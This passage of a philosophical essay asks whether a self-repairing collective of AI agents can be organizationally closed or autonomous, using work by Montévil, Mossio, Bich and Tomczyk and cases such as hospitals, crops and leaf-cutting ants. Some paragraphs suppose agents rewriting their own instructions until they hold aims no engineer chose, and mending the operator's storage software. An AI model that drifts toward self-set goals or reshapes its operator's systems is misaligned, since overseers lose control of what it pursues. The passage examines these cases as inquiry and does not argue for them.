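Trainers chose what to reward when they made the model, and somebody wrote the first version of the agents' instructions. Barandiaran and Almendros take this as evidence that a language model has no norms of its own. Its training reduces a measure of error that people chose, and that measure plays no part in keeping the system in existence. They also observe that a model can often find its mistakes when asked, but doesn't notice them unprompted.

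The repairing collective is better at noticing mistakes, because a failed test can trigger a repair when no person is watching. But it is no more the source of its own goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, reply to worries of this kind that every autonomous system starts with goals it didn't choose, whether a programmer set them or, metaphorically, "mother nature" did. In their view, an agent differs from other systems because it develops further goals from its own experience. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may then start trying to crack open other things it finds.

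Something similar could happen in the repairing collective. After two exemptions lapse without anyone noticing, an agent might add a rule to check all exemptions monthly. After a hundred such revisions, the instructions could contain aims that no engineer chose. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil didn't think that the language models of 2024 were agents yet, partly because people still prescribed what they should learn. But they thought one could argue that the characters in Park and colleagues' simulated town were agents, at least inside the simulation, because each character's plans drew on its own memories.

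The comparison with "mother nature" overlooks an important difference between natural selection and training. Natural selection has left bacteria with tendencies that mostly help them survive and multiply, whereas training rewards a model for giving answers that people want, whether or not those answers help preserve a particular set of invoice files. If an engineer told the agents to delete the files, they would probably do it, and by the standards of their training they would have done well. Mossio and Bich identify an organism's goal with the conditions of its own existence, but the goal that training gives these agents can differ from what keeps their collective in existence.

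The objection about training is still an objection to the agents' agency, because it shows that their goals don't arise from the closure of the files. It doesn't show that the files aren't closed, just as breeding cows for milk doesn't show that a cow isn't closed.

The two accounts of agency also differ on simple cases. For Barandiaran and colleagues, a bacterium that swims towards sugar is a model agent because it acts to maintain itself. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but don't act authentically, because what they do depends on their kind and not on what they have learned as individuals. An AI collective with a long memory and almost no closure might do well by Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's criteria and badly by those of Barandiaran and colleagues. Evidence that a collective develops new goals is therefore not evidence that it is closed.

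### From human groups to groups of programs

Tomczyk argues that things that aren't alive as wholes can be autonomous. In her view, some groups of people can meet all three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for agency. Language holds such a group together, and the members develop its norms among themselves. She borrows the example of a queue from the sociologist Dave Elder-Vass. The people waiting jointly sustain a norm that affects what each of them does, although none could impose it alone.

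She also discusses the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who treats communications, not people, as the components of a social system. Each communication leads to others, and together they form a closed network. This would suit the repairing collective, since its best candidates for closure are files, not agents. But John Mingers objects that the theory doesn't explain how communications arise from the people who produce them. He also points out that a group doesn't produce its members, who can leave it or belong to several groups at once. Both objections apply to the collective, because files don't rewrite themselves and the model that rewrites them may be working for thousands of other groups at the same time.

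Tomczyk thinks groups can be autonomous despite these problems, but she says their living members are directly responsible for the groups' norms and initiative. Her argument doesn't cover entirely artificial systems, though she doesn't rule out that someone will build an autonomous one. It is good evidence that a whole needn't be alive to be autonomous, but it gives little reason to think that a group can be autonomous if none of its members has needs or norms of its own.

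Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, discuss the case that Tomczyk leaves out. They argue that in groups of software agents, neither the individual programs nor the group is really an agent, because neither sets its own boundaries or has goals that serve its own persistence. They think this could change in principle, but engineers would have to design programs whose interactions create the conditions for a new agent to emerge. Even then, they say, the new agent would be made of parts that aren't agents, which is not what they mean by collective agency.

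Software has changed a great deal since 2015, so their verdict on the programs of that time can't settle the matter, but their reasons are still useful. They cite a simulation in which flocks form because each bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' speed and direction, and stays near the centre. The flock exists only while the birds follow these three rules, so it can't adapt by changing them. The fixed collective has the same limitation because its agents can't change the files that organize their work, whereas the repairing collective can change those files and carry on.

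Stapleton and Froese find a better candidate for collective agency in colonies of ants, bees and termites. Workers in a colony can't survive alone. They rear new members, keep out strangers, and respond to changes in the colony's temperature and food stores by bringing them back within a safe range. The number of failed tests in the repairing collective is a little like a colony's temperature, since it affects what the agents do next and their repairs bring it down. But the operator's software starts new agents and decides which ones get access, whereas ants rear their own young. Each ant is also alive and maintains its own body, unlike the agents.

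They also describe a case more favourable to the repairing collective. A cell could in theory maintain itself without moving if its surroundings met all its needs, and they point out that some bacteria living inside other organisms come close. Such a cell would produce itself but do nothing to secure its supplies, so it would fall short of agency. A collective that mends its own files while an operator provides everything else resembles it in that respect. But even these bacteria have their own ribosomes, whereas the collective does all its mending with a model the operator supplies.

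## Should the maintainers be counted as part of the system?

Without the operator, the repairing collective has four files and at most five links between them. Someone who finds this too little could object to the method and insist that the operator belongs in the set. A patient and her hospital would then form one organizationally closed system, as would a crop and its farmer, or an AI collective and its operator.

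Tomczyk describes a similar argument by Cummins (2014) in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*. Barandiaran and colleagues deny that a kitten acts when its mother warms it, but if an observer treats the whole feline family as one system, the activity starts inside that system. Tomczyk reasons similarly about a person working with a computer program, and counts the pair as one agent. She grants that only the person sets the system's boundaries, but thinks it doesn't matter which part does.

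A system that includes its maintainers is organizationally closed only if they also depend on what they maintain. An observer can draw a line around a kitten and its mother, but that doesn't make the kitten maintain her. Suckling keeps her milk flowing but does very little for her heart or liver.

### Closure belongs to the largest set

Montévil and Mossio's rule for parts of larger closed systems seems to support counting the maintainers as part of the system, because it counts only the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description as closed. The heart and lungs, for example, maintain each other, but they belong to a larger set of organs that maintain one another, and only that larger set is closed.

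The rule is useful in practice because nobody has a complete map of the constraints in any organism. If every loop in an incomplete map counted as a closed system, the heart and lungs would count as one on their own. If biologists needed a complete map first, they could hardly call anything closed. Choosing the largest known set avoids both results, but a newly discovered link can change the verdict.

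If two partners in a symbiosis depend directly on each other, the largest set includes both of them, and neither is closed on its own. Most organisms have partners of some kind, so the rule might deny closure to most organisms, which Montévil and Mossio admit would be a serious weakness in their account. *The Interactive Construction of Biological Individuality Through Biotic Entrenchment* goes further and re-examines the basic claim that every organism has some form of closure.

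Montévil and Mossio offer three answers, one for each way in which organisms can be joined.

### Hunters and cooks

The first answer covers groups like the hunters and cooks, who need one another but presumably depend on the hunt only indirectly. If dependence is indirect in even one direction, the members count as separate systems, so each person remains a closed system but the group is not a closed system.

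This answer relies heavily on the unproven requirement of direct dependence. Food must always be digested before it maintains anything, so the requirement almost automatically separates eaters from whoever feeds them. Without it, the patient and her hospital might count as one closed system.

### Counting dependencies across a boundary

Some partners depend on each other directly, and for them Montévil and Mossio propose a measure called the tendency to closure. We choose a volume of space V inside one organism and count K(V), the number of dependencies within V that belong to the larger closed system. Then we expand V and measure how fast K(V) rises.

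Suppose two bacteria lie a short distance apart. Each has 40 dependencies among its own constraints, and two more dependencies connect the two cells. The numbers are invented, but Montévil and Mossio expect this pattern.

| What the expanding volume contains | Dependencies inside, K(V) | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the first cell | 6 | 6 |
| Most of the first cell | 18 | 12 |
| All of the first cell, with its membrane | 40 | 22 |
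| The first cell and the gap | 40 | 0 |
| The first cell and part of the second | 46 | 6 |
| The first cell and most of the second | 58 | 12 |
| Both cells | 82 | 24 |

The count jumps when the volume takes in a membrane, because many other constraints depend on the membrane. The count stays level across the gap, then rises again through the second cell. The last step adds 24 instead of 22 because the volume now contains both shared dependencies. Montévil and Mossio also sort dependencies by the distance they span, so these two would appear separately as long-range links.

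Under the rule, only the pair is closed. But the plateau in the middle shows that the pair consists of two tightly organized parts with a little exchange between them. The measure treats closure as a matter of degree rather than a yes or no. For example, Montévil and Mossio conjecture that a biofilm has a weaker tendency to closure than a single bacterium.

The count has weaknesses, and they acknowledge that the treatment is preliminary. We need to know roughly where the cells are before we can choose the starting volume. The totals also depend on how finely we describe the parts, as with the instructions that an agent could split into forty files.

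Software poses a further difficulty because the physical location of the collective's files isn't useful. Copies may be in several buildings, on drives that also hold other customers' data. We could add components in some other order, such as by who has permission to change them, but the order we chose could create a level stretch or hide one, whereas a cell's physical layout limits the choice of order.

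### Cells inside an animal

The third answer concerns closed systems made of many smaller ones. A liver cell maintains its own enzymes and membrane, and it is also part of an animal that is itself closed. Montévil and Mossio argue that the cell usually keeps its closure because a single cell isn't a constraint on the animal.

A single cell, for example, has a negligible effect on the animal's blood sugar, and the shape of a blood vessel does not depend on any one cell in its wall. The tissue, made of very many cells, shapes the flow of blood, so it belongs to the animal's closed set. The cell's closure is nested inside the animal's but separate from it. Montévil and Mossio call this a difference in levels of organization and suggest that ecosystems may be a further level.

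This is the most useful of their answers for hospitals and operators, which usually look after many patients or many collectives at once.

### Exchanging materials and exerting control

For Bich, the answer depends on what passes between the partners. He sees no reason to redraw any boundary when a host and its bacteria only trade amino acids, since every organism exchanges materials with its surroundings.

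Control differs from exchange. *Glycemia Regulation* defines biological control as the capacity to modify a system's dynamics towards a certain state, and says this implies an asymmetry between the controller and what it controls. Bich's example is the partnership between land plants and the fungi in their roots. The fungi receive carbon and the plants receive nitrogen and phosphate, but beyond this exchange, each partner also acts on the other's processes, and together they develop and adjust a contact surface inside the plant's root cells. Bich says this cross-control can create a new, larger integration while each organism keeps its own closure.

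His last point conflicts with a literal reading of the largest-set rule, under which two systems that depend directly on each other would be closed only as a pair. Bich's version is easier to accept, because a plant doesn't stop repairing its leaves when a fungus enters its roots.

### A hospital and one patient

A patient can depend on a hospital directly. Staff exert control over her body when they adjust her drugs, and a surgeon's stitches may be enough to restore the shape of an artery. The hospital depends on her only indirectly, if at all, because the money that she or her insurer pays passes through the accounts department before it buys a new valve for a ventilator.

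A hospital that treats thousands of people a year loses almost nothing when one of them goes elsewhere, just as an animal loses almost nothing when one liver cell dies. The hospital does need patients as a group. The third answer describes this situation, in which the members keep whatever closure they have.

A private nurse with a single client is a better case for the proposal, because she may depend on that client for her whole income. But she still has to spend that income on food and digest the food, so she is in the same position as the hunters and cooks.

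The answer also depends on the time scale. The hospital's equipment is fixed during a single breath, but over several years, income from patients affects which machines the hospital buys and which wards it closes. Someone looking at only one day would miss the hospital's dependence on its patients.

### People and their crops

Rice, wheat and maize supply roughly half of the calories people eat, so human populations depend heavily on plants that depend on farmers. *Can a Symbiont (Also) Be Food?* treats many farmer-crop pairs as symbioses, provided the crop is crucial to the farmer's fitness under at least some conditions. Staple crops easily meet this standard.

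Farmers and maize are partners, but they probably don't form one closed system. Farmers control a good deal about maize, including which seeds grow and where. In exchange, maize gives people starch, but this is material that their bodies must digest before it maintains anything, so control runs mainly from people to maize.

Maize and people also depend on each other over different timescales. Maize needs farmers to sow it every year, whereas people who lose one harvest can often live for months on stores or other foods. Nobody depends on a particular maize plant. The dependence is between populations, and it does not change how closed each plant or person is.

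### Ants and their fungus

Leaf-cutting ants come closer to what the proposal needs. *Proteomics reveals synergy between biomass degrading enzymes and inorganic Fenton chemistry* reports that the ants cut leaves, chew them into small pieces, mix the pieces with faecal fluid and place the mixture on the growing parts of a fungus garden. *Insect–fungus interactions* describes how they also suppress competing microbes. The fungus grows nutrient-rich swellings called gongylidia, which the workers detach and feed to the larvae.

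*The fungus Escovopsis* distinguishes "lower" ant agriculture, in which the fungus can also live outside the colony, from "higher" agriculture, in which it can't. *Dry habitats were crucibles of domestication in the evolution of agriculture* presents evidence that the fungi became domesticated in dry places. A fungus that left a nest there would presumably have struggled to survive, which may help explain how the fungi came to depend completely on the ants.

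Farming ants and the fungi they grow have both lost abilities. *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis* compares the genomes of seven ant species and their fungi. The ants lost the ability to make arginine, an amino acid, early in their history as farmers. The fungi lost part of an enzyme that attacks lignin, the tough material in wood, and now have fewer enzymes that break down carbohydrates. The ants also came to rely on a single lineage of fungus, whereas people grow many crops.

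All this shows that the ants and the fungus need each other much more than people and maize do. It is less clear whether they depend on each other directly. The ants control where the fungus grows and what it grows on, but the fungus must still digest the leaves before it can build anything, and the larvae must digest the gongylidia. The fungus also supplies arginine, which the ants can no longer make, but arginine is a material, so supplying it is an exchange.

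The enzymes in the faecal fluid are more interesting, because enzymes are constraints. Many of them come from the fungus and pass through the ants undigested. The ants move these constraints of the fungus's own to where they are useful, which helps the fungus but doesn't give it control over the ants' bodies.

So even the ants and their fungus may fall short of strict closure, though they would meet it if a chemical from the fungus directly shaped the ants' development. The larvae need regular feeding, so a gap of days matters to them, while a garden takes weeks to use up its leaves. A biologist would have to follow the nest for at least that long to map how each depends on the other.

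### An operator and its agents

An operator plainly maintains its collective. What it gets back may be revenue, code or both.

Suppose the company sells its invoice checks, and the repairing collective earns all of the company's income. Without the collective, the company would go bankrupt and the servers would then stop. This is a loop, but the money must pass through customers, accountants and suppliers before a technician replaces a fan, and someone must decide to spend it on the fan. The loop is also slow, since a company with savings can run servers for months without income. It would count as closure by the standard of *The Triadic Principle of Biology* only if the company and the collective jointly produced and maintained the constraints that make their own operation possible.

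A large operator hardly depends on any single collective anyway. Anthropic has tens of thousands of agents, so losing three would barely affect it.

Code is a more serious candidate because a program can be a constraint on the operator's own processes, but most code still won't qualify. For example, a program that the agents write for the payroll department helps the company pay its technicians, which benefits the agents only indirectly, as revenue does.

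But suppose the agents also mend the program that saves their files, and their tests decide whether each repair is good enough to keep. The program then depends directly on the tests, which also depend directly on it because saving is the last step in storing a new version. This loop can work within minutes, with control in both directions.

The largest closed set now has five members: the four files and the storage program. This extends the collective into the operator's software, which supports part of the proposal, but it adds only one program. The model and the operator's buildings, chips and engineers stay outside because nothing in the set maintains them directly. Including the whole company would require showing a return link of this kind for every part of it.

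### What including the operator would cost

Even if someone showed that the collective and its maintainers together form a closed system, this would not establish that the collective is an individual, because the collective would be only a part of that system. By the same reasoning, a patient who was closed only together with her hospital would be a part of the hospital, as an organ is part of a body.

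Counting the maintainers as part of the system also changes which organization the agents' functions belong to. Under the conditions that *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* takes from Moreno and Mossio, a part has its function in whichever organization is closed. If that organization is the company, an agent's repair to a script would have the function of helping to maintain the company. The repair would not be evidence that the collective maintains itself, just as a kidney's filtering of blood is not evidence that the kidney maintains itself.

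Much of the larger system's closure would also come from the people in it. An operator's engineers have hearts and livers that maintain one another, so any system that includes the engineers will contain something closed, with or without the agents. Tomczyk's human-and-computer pairs have the same weakness as evidence about the computer, because the person supplies the self-maintenance.

### Small closed systems inside large ones

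A defender of the collective can answer that cells remain closed inside a closed animal, so collectives can remain closed inside a closed company. This is a good reply, but it only protects closure that a collective already has. To have it, the collective would need constraints that maintain one another even when we don't count the operator as part of the system. The fixed collective doesn't meet this condition because all its files depend on engineers, and being part of a closed company doesn't give it closure of its own.

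The repairing collective passes this part of the test. It would also have to be separate from the larger system, either because the operator depends on it only indirectly or because its contribution is negligible. A collective that is one of ten thousand probably qualifies, but the collective that maintains its operator's storage program does not, because the largest-set rule would move closure from its four files to the set of five.

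Under this rule, strangely, two collectives with identical files and agents could differ in closure because one is more useful to its operator. But the rule only determines which set is called closed. Montévil and Mossio distinguish closure from mutual dependence, which any subset can have, and the four files keep their five links either way. It seems more informative to report both what remains when we set the operator aside and what larger set, if any, that remainder belongs to.

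A stronger worry is that an operator controls how its agents come to be, whereas a company that owned a self-repairing system might leave it alone. Honey bees suggest that such control needn't remove closure at the level below. Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019), in *Revising the Superorganism*, argue that a colony governs the development of its members, against the common view that its order arises only from local interactions. Any fertilized egg can become a queen or a worker. Workers build a large cell for a future queen and feed the larva royal jelly, which changes how her genes operate. Chemical signals from the queen and the young also slow or speed up the workers' development, and old foragers can turn back into nurses.

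Bich places ant nests among ecological systems, in which organisms act on one another's external conditions. Royal jelly and these signals act inside another bee's body, so by his distinction they look more like control. Either way, every bee has a gut and a heart that help maintain each other. An operator can similarly turn one copy of a model into a planner and another into a tester by changing their instructions. But a tester has no organs, so any closure at the lower level must be in the files it shares with the other agents.
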